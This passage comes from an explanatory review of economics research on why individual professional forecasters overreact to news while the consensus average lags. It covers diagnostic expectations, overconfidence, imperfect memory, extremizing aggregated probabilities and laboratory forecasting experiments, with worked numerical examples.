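The US estimates have the same signs throughout, though several are too imprecise to be strong evidence on their own. For GDP prices, the consensus became less sluggish after 1992 and individual overreaction became stronger. The individual result for real GDP growth nearly disappeared.

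The euro-area results do not replicate this pattern. Neither inflation coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the individual coefficient for real GDP has the opposite sign from overreaction. Broer and Kohlhas attribute this to the short sample, which starts in 2000. But the individual GDP coefficient is more than twice its standard error, so forecasters of euro-area growth appear to have underreacted individually.

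*Behavioral underpinnings of overreaction in inflation expectations across economic agents* (Cornand, Hubert and Portier, 2025) compares US inflation forecasts from several groups, using data up to 2020. In every group, most individuals overreacted and a minority underreacted. Overreaction was strongest among the policymakers on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, followed by households, professional forecasters and the industry economists in the Livingston Survey.

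The average forecast underreacted among professionals and industry economists, but not among households or policymakers. Individual overreaction can therefore occur without underreaction in the average forecast. The household result also conflicts with the slope of 0.74 that Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated for consumers, which indicates underreaction.

The evidence on households is the weakest part of this comparison. The Michigan survey interviews most people only twice, so most households contribute a single revision. Cornand and colleagues acknowledge that their household estimate relies almost entirely on differences between people. Careless answers can also look like overreaction, because an answer that is accidentally too high raises the revision and lowers the error.

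None of these individual samples includes the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, but there is more recent evidence for the consensus. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) examines the average forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in several periods, including the COVID years. It finds that errors in one quarter tended to recur in the next, and that adding about half of the last error to the new average forecast often made it noticeably more accurate.

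That is consistent with a consensus that still adjusts too slowly, but it comes from a different test. Errors can recur because forecasters are slow to notice a lasting change in the economy, however they respond to quarterly news. The benefit of the correction also largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, close to the horizon at which Bordalo and colleagues measured overreaction.

### Which information do forecasters overreact to?

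A negative individual coefficient reflects a forecaster's net response to everything she learned in three months, so she may have overreacted to some of it and ignored the rest. In an earlier version of their paper, Broer and Kohlhas concluded that individuals overrespond to both private and public information, but the findings in the published version are more mixed.

Broer and Kohlhas regressed individual inflation forecast errors on public signals available when forecasters answered. If forecasts turn out too high after a signal of higher inflation, that suggests forecasters overreacted to the signal. They found this pattern for the previous round's consensus forecast and for past inflation. They found the opposite for exchange rate changes and the unemployment rate, so forecasters seem to have underreacted to those. The signals move together, and the estimates do not isolate how much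 weight forecasters gave to each.

In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) extended this work by using the survey form itself. They first re-ran the regressions at horizons of one, two and three quarters, using the same Survey of Professional Forecasters variables and years as Bordalo and colleagues. The pattern was similar, with many individual coefficients significantly negative and only those for unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate significantly positive.

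Adam and colleagues then estimated how much of each revision came from public news and how much from the panelist's previous forecast. They interpret the residual as mainly private information. The form prints the latest official figure for each variable next to the space for the forecast, so panelists can hardly miss it. The public news for each panelist is the difference between that figure and her own forecast of it in the previous round, so it varies from person to person.

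All three parts predicted errors, contrary to rational expectations:

- Forecasters stayed too close to their previous forecasts, for every variable and at every horizon.
- They overreacted to the residual information in almost all cases.
- They underreacted to the public news for most variables, though for some they overreacted.

The residual measures private information imperfectly because it also contains public news that the form does not list, such as a fall in the stock market, and any mistakes in filling in the form.

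Even so, the split may help explain why Fuhrer found that people cling to their earlier forecasts while Bordalo and colleagues found that they revise too far. A forecaster can do both if she gives too much weight to her own earlier view and her own reading of the latest evidence, and too little to the figures that everyone on the panel can see.

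## Why does an average lag when its members react too strongly?

The average forecast can move too little even when each forecaster puts too much weight on their own reading of the news.

Suppose every member of a panel starts with the same growth forecast. The outlook then changes by an amount x, which has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Panelists don't see x directly. Each gets a private signal equal to x plus noise, which is independent across panelists and has a variance of 3. A rational panelist should therefore revise her forecast by 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, of her signal. If everyone instead reacts 50 percent too strongly, which is about the average that Bordalo and colleagues estimate for their series, each panelist revises by 37.5 percent of her signal.

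### One panelist and the whole panel

For a single panelist, the revision is 0.375 × (x + noise) and the error is x minus the revision. The slope of the error-on-revision regression is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the revision:

variance of revision = 0.375² × (1 + 3) = 0.5625

covariance = 0.375 − 0.5625 = −0.1875

individual coefficient = −0.1875 / 0.5625 = −0.33

On average, she overshoots by a third of each revision.

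In a very large panel, the noise cancels out and the average signal is x itself. The average revision is 0.375x, which leaves an average error of 0.625x:

consensus coefficient = 0.625 / 0.375 = 1.67

If x is +2 points, the average forecast rises by 0.75 points and is still 1.25 points too low. Individual revisions vary widely around that average. If the noise is normally distributed, about one panelist in eight gets a signal misleading enough that she lowers her forecast.

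The individual coefficient can show overreaction even though nearly everyone ends up below the truth in that quarter, because it covers many quarters, including those in which the outlook hardly changed. Noise makes up 75% of the variance in a panelist's signal, so her large revisions are often due largely to noise and tend to overshoot. A large revision in the panel's average contains almost no noise, so it is good evidence that the outlook has changed, and by more than the average has moved.

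### From one forecaster to forty

Averaging the signals of N panelists reduces the variance of the noise from 3 to 3/N. Someone who saw that average signal should therefore revise by 1/(1 + 3/N) of it, while the panel revises by only 0.375 of it. The slope depends on the ratio of the two:

slope = correct gain for the average signal / gain in use − 1

| Panelists | Correct gain for their average signal | Slope if all overreact by half | Slope if all are rational |
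|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 2.08 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 2.72 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

With two panelists, the slope is already slightly positive. With forty, about as many as the Survey of Professional Forecasters had in the years Bordalo and colleagues studied, it is close to the slope for a very large panel. A forecaster who saw all forty signals should move 93 percent of the way to their average, but the panel's average forecast moves only 37.5 percent of the way. This is because each panelist discounts their own signal for noise, and that discount remains in the average forecast even though averaging cancels most of the noise.

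The last column shows that overreaction makes the lag smaller. A rational panel would lag more because its members would discount their signals more heavily. In this example, overreaction raises the mean squared error of an individual forecast from 0.75 to 0.81 but lowers that of a forty-person average from 0.57 to 0.40. Teaching panelists not to overreact would improve their own forecasts but worsen the published average, unless someone rescaled it.

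A consensus of overreacting forecasters also keeps moving in one direction. Suppose the outlook has risen by 2 points and each panelist gets an independent signal about that change every quarter. Suppose also, as in Bordalo and colleagues' model, that people overreact only to the latest signal and weigh older ones correctly. The average forecast is then up by 0.75 points after one quarter, 0.95 after two and 1.10 after three.

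### How much overreaction would remove the lag?

Let Σ be the variance of x, σ² the variance of the noise and θ the degree of overreaction, so that θ is 0.5 in the example. The gain in use is (1 + θ) × Σ/(Σ + σ²). A very large panel lags as long as this gain is below one, which is the case when

θ < σ²/Σ

In the example σ²/Σ is 3, so members of a large panel would have to react four times as strongly as a rational forecaster to eliminate the lag. The multiple falls to about 3.7 in a panel of forty and 1.6 in a panel of two.

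Bordalo and colleagues derived this condition for a large panel that forecasts a series with continual new shocks. They also showed that

individual coefficient = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]

where ρ is the persistence of the series. With θ at 0.5, the coefficient is −0.33 if ρ is zero, as in the example, and −0.30 if ρ is one. It is slightly weaker for persistent series because each revision also removes the previous quarter's excess, which makes revisions more variable without helping to predict the new error.

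The variance of the noise does not appear in this formula, but it affects the consensus coefficient, so the two coefficients together give a rough idea of both overreaction and noise. For nominal GDP, the consensus coefficient was 0.56 and the individual coefficient was −0.22. In the simple one-shot example, these values imply that forecasters used a gain of 1/1.56, or 0.64, when the correct gain was 0.78 × 0.64, or 0.50. They therefore reacted about 28 percent too strongly to signals whose noise had about the same variance as x. They would have had to react 100 percent too strongly for the consensus to stop lagging. For federal government consumption, where both coefficients were negative, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.75, so even the average overshot.

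The model also predicts that the consensus coefficient will exceed the individual one whenever panelists have some private noise, however strongly they react. It did in all 22 series. This supports the mechanism but does not prove it, because random errors in the submitted forecasts would also cancel out in the average and create a gap.

### When everyone sees the same signal

Suppose the panel receives one public signal with the same noise variance of 3. Everyone makes the same revision, so no noise cancels out in the average. The consensus overreacts exactly as much as its members do, and the slope is −0.33 for a panel of any size.

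Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each panelist sees one public and one private signal, whose combined precision (one divided by the variance of the noise) equals that of the single signal in the example. If the public signal provides a quarter of the total precision, the consensus coefficient in a very large panel falls from 1.67 to 0.52. It is 0.07 if the public signal provides half and −0.18 if it provides three quarters. It turns negative once the public share exceeds five ninths. The individual coefficient is −0.33 in every case.

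Bordalo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Replacing private information with equally precise public information lowers the consensus coefficient and leaves the individual coefficient unchanged. They suggest this may explain why the consensus lagged less for interest rates than for most other variables, since every forecaster can see market prices. This explanation fits long-term bond yields, for which individuals overreacted and the consensus coefficient was near zero. It fits short-term rates less well, because their market prices are also public, yet the consensus coefficient for the three-month Treasury rate was 0.60 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

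Publishing the survey's average does not eliminate the lag either, because by the time the average comes out, panelists have new private information that it does not include. Bordalo and colleagues obtained very similar results when they let forecasters learn the previous period's true state of the economy, which in their model is equivalent to seeing the previous consensus.

### Why public statistics leave room for private noise

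Forecasters can form different impressions of the same official statistics, and those impressions are in effect private. Michael Woodford used this idea to study how monetary policy affects output. Robert Lucas had argued in the 1970s that an unexpected increase in spending raises output because firms cannot tell at first that spending has risen everywhere. Critics replied that figures for the money supply come out within weeks, but the effects on output last for many quarters.

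*Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy* (Woodford 2001, published 2003) attributes the lag to limited attention. In Woodford's model, each firm perceives total spending with its own random error, even though the figures are public, so it adjusts its estimate only partway. In one example, the perception errors have four times the variance of the shocks to spending. The average estimate then makes 40 percent of the adjustment immediately and has completed about 80 percent two periods later.

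Woodford's firms are fully rational. Bordalo and colleagues added overreaction to models of this kind.

Woodford also showed that people's estimates of what others think adjust more slowly than their estimates of the facts. A firm that has noticed a rise in spending cannot be sure that other firms have noticed it, and is even less sure that they believe others have. When he repeats this reasoning to the eighth level in the same example, the average estimate takes nine periods to make 80 percent of the adjustment. A panelist who wanted to correct for the group's lag would face a similar difficulty, because her only new evidence of what the others have seen is her own signal, which she has already used in her forecast.

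### Three people and a probability

The same problem arises when people forecast whether something will happen. It is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50 percent has a log-odds of 0, 73 percent has a log-odds of about 1, and 95 percent has a log-odds of about 3. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

Suppose three people start at even odds and each finds independent evidence worth one unit. Each correctly reports 73 percent, so their average is also 73 percent. But someone with all three units of evidence should report 95 percent. Neither the mean nor the median of the three forecasts can reach 95 percent, because both must fall within the forecasts' range. If each person overreacted by treating the evidence as worth 1.5 units, all three would report 82 percent, and their average would still be too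 low.

Averaging therefore removes noise but does not accumulate the forecasters' separate evidence. Data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments give this distinction some support. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues find in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also extract more of the forecasters' information.

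A common remedy is to extremize the average, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. One way is to multiply its log-odds by a factor a greater than one:

new probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

In the example with three rational people, the correct factor is 3.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an aggregated forecast away from 50 percent tends to improve it. One reason is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the best estimate is 90 percent, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50 percent. The median largely avoids this problem. The other reason is that forecasters know they lack some of the available information and moderate their answers accordingly, which affects the median as well as the mean. Baron and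 colleagues do not regard this moderation as a bias, because each forecaster may be well calibrated given what she knows.

They tested the method on 80 two-option questions about international events from the first year of a forecasting tournament with almost 2,000 participants. For each question, they divided forecasters into experts and non-experts by self-rated expertise. They then sought the factor that minimised the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

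| Forecast | Best factor | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

As expected, the median needed less adjustment than the mean, and experts needed less than non-experts, presumably because experts thought they were missing less information. A median of 60 percent would become 67 percent for experts and 72 percent for non-experts. If hundreds of forecasters had started at even odds with entirely independent evidence, the correct adjustment factor would have been in the hundreds. The actual factors were far smaller, so the participants must have shared most of their evidence or overreacted to it.

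In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also combined forecasts using a method with one adjustable parameter. The method outperformed several widely used alternatives on data from more than 1,300 experts and 69 geopolitical events.

A good extremizing factor is easier to find after the outcomes are known than before. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a forecasting forum, is therefore sceptical of extremizing, which gives the analyst an extra parameter to choose. Baron and colleagues chose their factors using the same questions they scored them on. Leaving out one question at a time hardly changed the factors, but that does not show how well they would work on new questions.

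### When extremizing is a mistake

If the three people had read the same article, they would have one unit of evidence between them, and 73 percent would be the correct answer. Multiplying the log-odds by 3 would count the article three times and produce 95 percent. The table below adds a case in which half of each person's evidence is shared and half is private.

| Evidence | Correct probability | Factor if all are rational | Factor if all overreact by half |
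|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 95% | 3 | 2 |
| Half shared | 88% | 2 | 1.33 |
| All shared | 73% | 1 | 0.67 |

A factor below one moves the average back towards even odds. That is the right adjustment when everyone has overreacted to the same evidence, just as the growth consensus overreacts when its members all see one public signal. Baron and colleagues report later finding cases where the best factor was below one, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

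The right factor therefore depends on how the forecasters got their information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity (2015)* shows in a formal model that the need to extremize grows with the total information a group has and, separately, with how much that information differs among its members. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the argument to quantities such as growth rates. Satopää and Ungar expect close-knit teams to need little adjustment and people with very different sources to need a lot. Forecasters who discuss a question or can see each other's numbers have already pooled some of their evidence, so a factor estimated on isolated forecasters would be too high for them.

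The direction can also be wrong. Pushing a probability away from 50 percent makes sense only if the forecasters started there. Suppose instead that events of a certain kind happen 10 percent of the time, and three people who know this each find one unit of independent evidence that the event will happen. Each reports 23 percent. The combined evidence justifies 69 percent, but tripling the log-odds of their average would reduce it to 3 percent. The adjustment has to start from the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general:

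combined log-odds = base-rate log-odds + a × (average log-odds − base-rate log-odds)

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also defines extremizing as moving the average away from the base rate, and it tests a method that can move the average either away from it or toward it. On several public data sets, the method made the average less extreme in 18 to 73 percent of cases. This happened far more often when the individual forecasts lay on both sides of the base rate.

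## Why would a forecaster react too strongly?

Noisy private signals account for why the average forecast lags, but individual overreaction needs another explanation. Bordalo and colleagues attribute it to diagnostic expectations, in which a forecaster overestimates the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. In rival theories, she trusts her own information too much, relies on too simple a model of the economy, or has forgotten part of what she knew.

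### From representativeness to a forecast

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the representativeness heuristic, which means roughly that people find an outcome more likely the more typical it seems of what they have just learned. Bordalo and colleagues measure how representative an outcome is by comparing two probabilities:

representativeness = probability after the news / probability without the news

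"Without the news" means that a signal arrived but matched the forecast exactly, so it held no surprise. An outcome can be highly representative and still improbable, as long as the news has made it much more likely than before. The forecaster then distorts the correct probability:

believed probability = correct probability × representativeness^θ / Z

Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. The exponent θ is the diagnosticity, and at θ = 0 there is no distortion. Suppose a weak jobs report changes the outlook for next year:

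| Outcome | Without the news | Correct, after the news | Ratio | Believed, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 5% | 10% | 2.00 | 14% |
| Slow growth | 55% | 60% | 1.09 | 61% |
| Fast growth | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 25% |

The forecaster is right that a recession has become more likely but exaggerates the increase. Bordalo and colleagues think of this as a fault in recall. She has the correct probabilities in memory, but the outcomes she associates with the news come to mind more easily than others.

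For a normally distributed variable, the distortion shifts the whole forecast. Let m be the correct forecast after the news, m₀ the forecast without it and V the variance of the remaining uncertainty. V is the same in both cases, because she has received a signal either way. The ratio of two normal curves with equal variance is proportional to exp[(m − m₀)x/V], which rises with x when the news is good. Raising it to the power θ and multiplying it by the correct curve gives another normal curve, with the same variance and a new mean:

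believed mean = m + θ × (m − m₀)

Since m − m₀ is the gain times the surprise, the updating rule becomes

new forecast = rational old forecast + (1 + θ) × gain × surprise

Suppose the rational old forecast is 2 percent, the signal points to 4 percent and the correct gain is one half. A rational forecaster goes to 3 percent, and one with a θ of 0.5 goes to 3.5 percent. If the next quarter's signal is exactly 3 percent, it contains no surprise to exaggerate, so the second forecaster returns to 3 percent. Her forecast falls by 0.5 percentage points without any news, because the rule starts from the rational old forecast and not from the number she submitted.

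### The coefficient that follows

The updating rule determines how strongly a forecaster's revisions should predict her errors. Let n(t) be the revision that a rational forecaster would make in quarter t. A forecaster with diagnostic expectations makes it too large, and she also withdraws what remains of last quarter's exaggeration:

revision = (1 + θ) × n(t) − θρ × n(t−1)

error = rational forecaster's error − θ × n(t)

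Rational revisions are unpredictable, so n(t) and n(t−1) are uncorrelated, and neither is correlated with the rational forecaster's error. If each has variance v, the covariance of error and revision is −θ(1 + θ)v and the variance of the revision is [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]v. Dividing one by the other removes v and gives the formula quoted earlier:

individual coefficient = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]

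With θ at 0.5, the coefficient weakens only from −0.33 to −0.31 when persistence rises from zero to 0.9. Longer horizons shrink the error and the revision by the same factor, so they don't change the coefficient.

### Errors that follow real news

Bordalo and colleagues use "kernel of truth" to mean that beliefs move in the direction of real news, but too far. A forecaster's exaggeration is a multiple of the correct revision, so the size of her error depends on how the series actually behaves.

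Volatility matters through the gain. Before each signal, her uncertainty Σ consists of what was left after the previous signal, carried forward, plus the variance of new shocks:

Σ = ρ² × Σσ²/(Σ + σ²) + variance of new shocks

With a persistence of 0.9, shocks with a standard deviation of 1 and private noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the correct gain is 0.45. If θ is 0.5, forecasters use a gain of 0.67, so the average of a large panel still lags. If the shocks are twice as large and the noise stays the same, the correct gain is 0.70 and forecasters use 1.05. The average now overshoots slightly, although the forecasters' psychology and their individual coefficient of −0.31 have not changed.

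This distinguishes the theory from adaptive expectations, an older model in which people forecast every series with the same fixed weighted average of past values. If forecasters understand persistence, they should revise their two-quarter and three-quarter forecasts more closely in step when a series is persistent. Bordalo and colleagues found that they do. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, a later review by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, argues that a theory of overreaction can in this way still assume that people look ahead.

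### How large is θ?

Researchers can't observe θ or the noise in private signals, so Bordalo and colleagues estimated both by simulation. They generated random private signals around the actual history of each series, computed the forecasts the model implies for each panelist, and searched for the values that best reproduced selected features of the real forecasts. They did this in three ways, and the last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in coefficients between series each version explains.

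| Features matched | Estimated θ | Individual coefficients | Consensus coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of errors and of revisions | 0.59 on average | 57% | 3% |
| Individual coefficient and variance of revisions | 0.42 on average | 85% | 42% |
| The same, with one θ for all series | 0.5 | 33% | 32% |

Related work by members of the same group found a higher θ of 0.9 for forecasts of credit spreads and company earnings. Estimated private noise was also large, with an average standard deviation 1.3 to 1.7 times that of the shocks.

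The average of 0.42 is pulled up by one very imprecise estimate, 5.46 for federal government consumption, which has a confidence interval from −3.4 to 27.9. The other 21 estimates average only about 0.15, and the median of all 22 is 0.19. The outlier arises because the individual coefficient for federal government consumption was −0.59, close to the lowest value the formula allows for any θ at a persistence of 0.8, which is about −0.61.

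The version that matches only variances avoids this problem and gave positive estimates of θ for every series, but its search excluded negative values, so it could not have found underreaction. For unemployment, it gave 0.3, while the version that matches the individual coefficient gave −0.28.

Bordalo and colleagues say in their introduction that the model captures about half of the variation in consensus rigidity, but the share in their detailed results is 32 to 42 percent, and the version based on variances explains almost none. These shares are squared correlations, which show whether the model's coefficients rise and fall with the estimated ones but not whether they are the right size. Most of the series have a persistence between 0.8 and 1. With θ at 0.5, the formula gives coefficients between −0.31 and −0.30 across that range, whereas the estimates ran from −0.59 to 0.34. Persistence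 may help rank the series, but the formula needs a different θ for each one to match the spread.

Some of that variation in θ may be real. Forecasters who overreact on one series tend to overreact on others, as one would expect if overreaction were partly a personal trait. Bordalo and colleagues also suggest that forecasters may put more effort into headline figures such as GDP and inflation, and so overreact less on them, but they did not test this.

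### Too much trust in one's own information

An overconfident forecaster underestimates the noise in her private signal, so she applies Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong inputs. If the signal's typical error is 1 point and she believes it is half a point, she assigns the signal four times its true precision. She therefore overreacts to her private information, though the average of many such forecasts can still underreact.

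Broer and Kohlhas found direct signs of overconfidence in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which also asks panelists how likely they think different ranges of inflation are. If panelists judged their uncertainty correctly, 95 percent intervals based on these answers would contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. Broer and Kohlhas's intervals contained it only 85 percent of the time. They also cite a lower estimate, 72 percent, from Giordani and Söderlind (2003).

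Diagnostic expectations would not produce a shortfall of this size, because in that model the forecaster's stated uncertainty is correct and only the centre of her forecast is wrong. With a correct gain of one half and a θ of 0.5, a 95 percent interval would still contain the outcome about 92 percent of the time. Something else must have made the panelists' intervals too narrow, though it isn't necessarily why they revise too far.

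Diagnostic expectations can produce a gain above one, as in the example with large shocks, but overconfidence can't, because even a forecaster who thinks her private signal is perfect will only move all the way to it. Bordalo and colleagues argue that gains above one are needed to explain forecasts of federal government consumption, where even the consensus overreacted. They add that people also overreact in experiments where all the information is public, which overconfidence in private information can't explain.

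### Models that are too simple

Fuster, Laibson and Mendel (2010), in *Natural Expectations and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, attribute overreaction to the forecaster's model of the economy. In their account, people form "intuitive expectations" by running regressions with too few variables, so they extrapolate recent changes too far. Natural expectations lie between intuitive and rational expectations.

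The mistake matters most for series that build up after a shock and then partly reverse. Fuster, Hebert and Laibson (2012), in *Natural Expectations, Macroeconomic Dynamics, and Asset Pricing*, study an economy like this, where people miss the reversal because they fit simple models to the available data. Suppose each quarter's value is 1.2 times the last one minus 0.4 times the one before. After a shock of 1, the series rises to 1.2, then falls to 1.04, 0.77, 0.51 and 0.30. A forecaster who uses only the latest value would estimate a persistence of 0.86 and predict 0.86, 0.73, 0.63, 0.54 and 0.46 for the same five quarters. Because she misses both the build-up and the reversal, her forecasts are too low for the first three quarters and too high from the fourth.

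A forecaster could reasonably use such a model. Nagel (2012), in *Discussion of Natural Expectations, Macroeconomic Dynamics, and Asset Pricing*, points out that the usual statistical criteria tend to favour models with few lags even in fairly large samples. People may also prefer simple models.

A forecaster with diagnostic expectations would instead expect the reversal and exaggerate it, along with the build-up. When Bordalo and colleagues ran a test with separate revisions to the one-quarter and two-quarter forecasts, they found that forecasters exaggerated both for most series with this pattern. That is evidence against neglect of longer lags among professionals, provided that two lags describe the series well. Natural expectations also can't explain on their own why the individual and consensus coefficients differ, because the two would be the same if everyone fit the same simple model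 to the same published data.

### Imperfect memory

A forecaster may also overweight new evidence because she no longer has all of the old evidence. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) assumes that people can keep only an imprecise record of their earlier thinking and make the best use of it. In the model, recent news gets disproportionate weight and forecasts vary at random from person to person. Average beliefs are also biased, and the bias never stops fluctuating. The model also explains overreaction in laboratory experiments.

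Suppose, to simplify, that everything a forecaster has learned so far has a precision of 3 and a new signal has a precision of 1. With perfect memory, she should give the new signal a weight of 1/4. If she remembers her earlier estimate with enough noise to halve its precision to 1.5, the best weight given what she remembers is 1/2.5, or 40 percent. If she uses that weight, an economist who compares her new forecast with the one she submitted last time would find an individual coefficient of −0.6, which looks like strong overreaction.

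In this account, overreaction should shrink when people have good records. The account therefore fits professionals less obviously, since they can look up the forecast they submitted last quarter. But they may still have forgotten much of the reasoning behind it, including how sure they were and which evidence they had already counted.

Sung (2021) applied the idea to professional forecasters and found that she needed both imprecise memory and noise in how people process new information to explain the pattern in the surveys. A forecaster should rely more on new evidence if she remembers old evidence poorly, but less if she processes the new evidence poorly.

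### Reactions to public news

These theories differ most clearly in their predictions about public news. Suppose a forecaster has three equally precise sources: her previous forecast, a new private signal and a new public figure. The public surprise is the difference between the public figure and her previous forecast. The table shows the weight she gives each source, followed by the slopes from regressing her errors on her revisions and on the public surprise.

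| Forecaster | Previous forecast | Private signal | Public figure | Individual coefficient | Slope on public surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrates new private signal | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Overrates old private signals too | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

A forecaster who overrates only her new private signal gives the public figure half the weight she should, but the public surprise does not predict her errors. When the public figure is above her previous forecast, the true value and her private signal both lie, on average, halfway between that forecast and the public figure. Relying too much on the private signal therefore does not push her forecast systematically up or down. Broer and Kohlhas proved that this holds generally for plain overconfidence. They also proved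 that forecasters who overreact to all new information, as diagnostic expectations imply, must have a negative slope on public signals.

The other overconfident forecaster based her previous forecast partly on private signals that she also overrated. In the example, she treats that forecast as twice as precise as it is. She therefore gives it too much weight relative to the public figure and underreacts to public news. Imprecise memory without noise in new information would instead make a forecaster overreact to public news, because it gives the latest news too much weight whatever its source.

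Professional inflation forecasters don't fit any single row. Broer and Kohlhas found that these forecasters overreacted to the previous consensus and to past inflation but underreacted to exchange rates and unemployment. The researchers took the nine economic indicators in this test from a European Central Bank list to avoid picking convenient ones. They put the probability that chance alone would produce all the slopes they found below 0.001.

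The direction can also depend on the horizon. The slope on the previous consensus was −0.19 (standard error 0.09) for year-ahead inflation forecasts and +0.11 (standard error 0.05) for forecasts two quarters ahead.

Part of this mixture could arise because forecasters neglect relevant variables. Someone who forecasts inflation mainly from past inflation will put too much weight on it and too little on exchange rates. Inattention could also reconcile diagnostic expectations with the apparent underreaction. Forecasters who perceive a public signal only roughly will appear to underreact to it, and Bordalo and colleagues claim only that people overreact to signals they attend to. But inattention can't explain why forecasters overreact to the previous consensus, so that result remains a problem for plain overconfidence.

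Broer and Kohlhas therefore add a second kind of overconfidence. Their forecasters also believe that their own information is better than other people's, which distorts how they interpret public signals that reflect other people's decisions. They think such a signal is less reliable than it is, so they discount it. They also underestimate how strongly others respond to events, so they read too much into any given movement. Suppose the consensus rises by 0.4 points because the outlook has improved by 1 point. A forecaster who thinks that others pass on only 20 percent of such a change, when they pass on 40 percent, will infer an improvement of 2 points. She may overreact or underreact, depending on which effect is stronger.

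Some evidence supports this assumption. Using a survey of company managers in New Zealand, Broer and Kohlhas calculated that managers on average considered their own inflation expectations 45 percent more accurate than those of others. They also report that forecasters underreact more to less precise public signals, as their model predicts. Still, a theory that allows errors in both directions is harder to refute than one that predicts errors in only one.

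### News printed on the form

Inattention is a weaker explanation in the test by Adam and colleagues, because the official figures they used as public news were printed on the survey form. Panelists mostly underreacted to those figures, clung to their previous forecasts and overreacted to the remaining, mainly private, information. Adam and colleagues proved that overconfidence in private information produces all three results in a model where forecasters update every quarter. Diagnostic expectations predict overreaction to the printed figures, and imprecise memory alone gives no reason to cling to an old forecast, so overconfidence fits this evidence better than either.

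The argument depends on whether the remaining information is private. To check, Adam and colleagues divided the unexplained part of each revision into the panel's average and each person's deviation from it. If the deviations are mostly private noise, they should make forecasts worse, while the average should contain useful evidence. Replacing each person's unexplained revision with the panel's average reduced the mean squared error for virtually every variable and horizon. Keeping only the deviation increased it. This is consistent with noisy private signals, but also with random errors in the submitted numbers. Forecasters who exaggerate their private views to stand out from competitors could produce a similar pattern.

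Adam and colleagues then fitted the overconfidence model to 14 variables. The estimates imply that forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of their private noise by a factor of about two to five. A forecaster whose private signal is typically off by 1 point would treat it as typically off by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The estimated overconfidence was statistically significant for every variable.

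The fitted model reproduces most of the target regression results, but its individual coefficients are consistently more negative than the real ones. Neither overconfidence in private information nor diagnostic expectations can explain the positive individual coefficients for unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate. For some variables, panelists overreacted even to the printed figures, which diagnostic expectations predict but this version of overconfidence does not.

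## Do laboratory experiments find the same overreaction?

Economists who study survey forecasts have to guess what each forecaster knew and how the economy generates the outcomes. In a laboratory experiment, they can control both by generating a series from a formula and showing participants only that series. They can then compare every forecast with the rational one.

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues ran five experiments with nearly 2,300 people for *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023). Participants overreacted to the latest value they had seen, more so when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

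### Forecasting a simulated series

A computer generated each series with the formula

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The long-run mean was zero and the shocks had a standard deviation of 20. If ρ is 0.6 and the current value is 40, the rational forecast is 24.

For the baseline experiment, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people in the US through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each person a process with one of six levels of persistence between 0 and 1. Participants saw 40 past values on a chart and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, seeing one new value after every round. They knew only that the process was stable and random.

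Each participant earned $1.80 plus a bonus for accuracy. A perfect forecast scored 100 points, a forecast off by 20 or more scored nothing, and 600 points were worth a dollar. A rational forecaster could expect about 2,800 points, or a bonus of about $4.70. The average participant scored 2,004 points and earned a bonus of $3.34, according to Afrouzi and colleagues' *Internet Appendix*.

To measure overreaction, Afrouzi and colleagues regressed forecasts of the next value on the current value. The slope is the implied persistence, the persistence the series would need for the forecasts to be right. They preferred this measure to the error-on-revision regression, which works poorly for series with low persistence because a rational forecaster hardly revises her forecasts of them.

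The table compares the persistence implied by participants' forecasts with the persistence that two standard models would produce, using the parameters Afrouzi and colleagues estimated from those forecasts.

| True persistence | Participants | Adaptive expectations | Diagnostic expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 |
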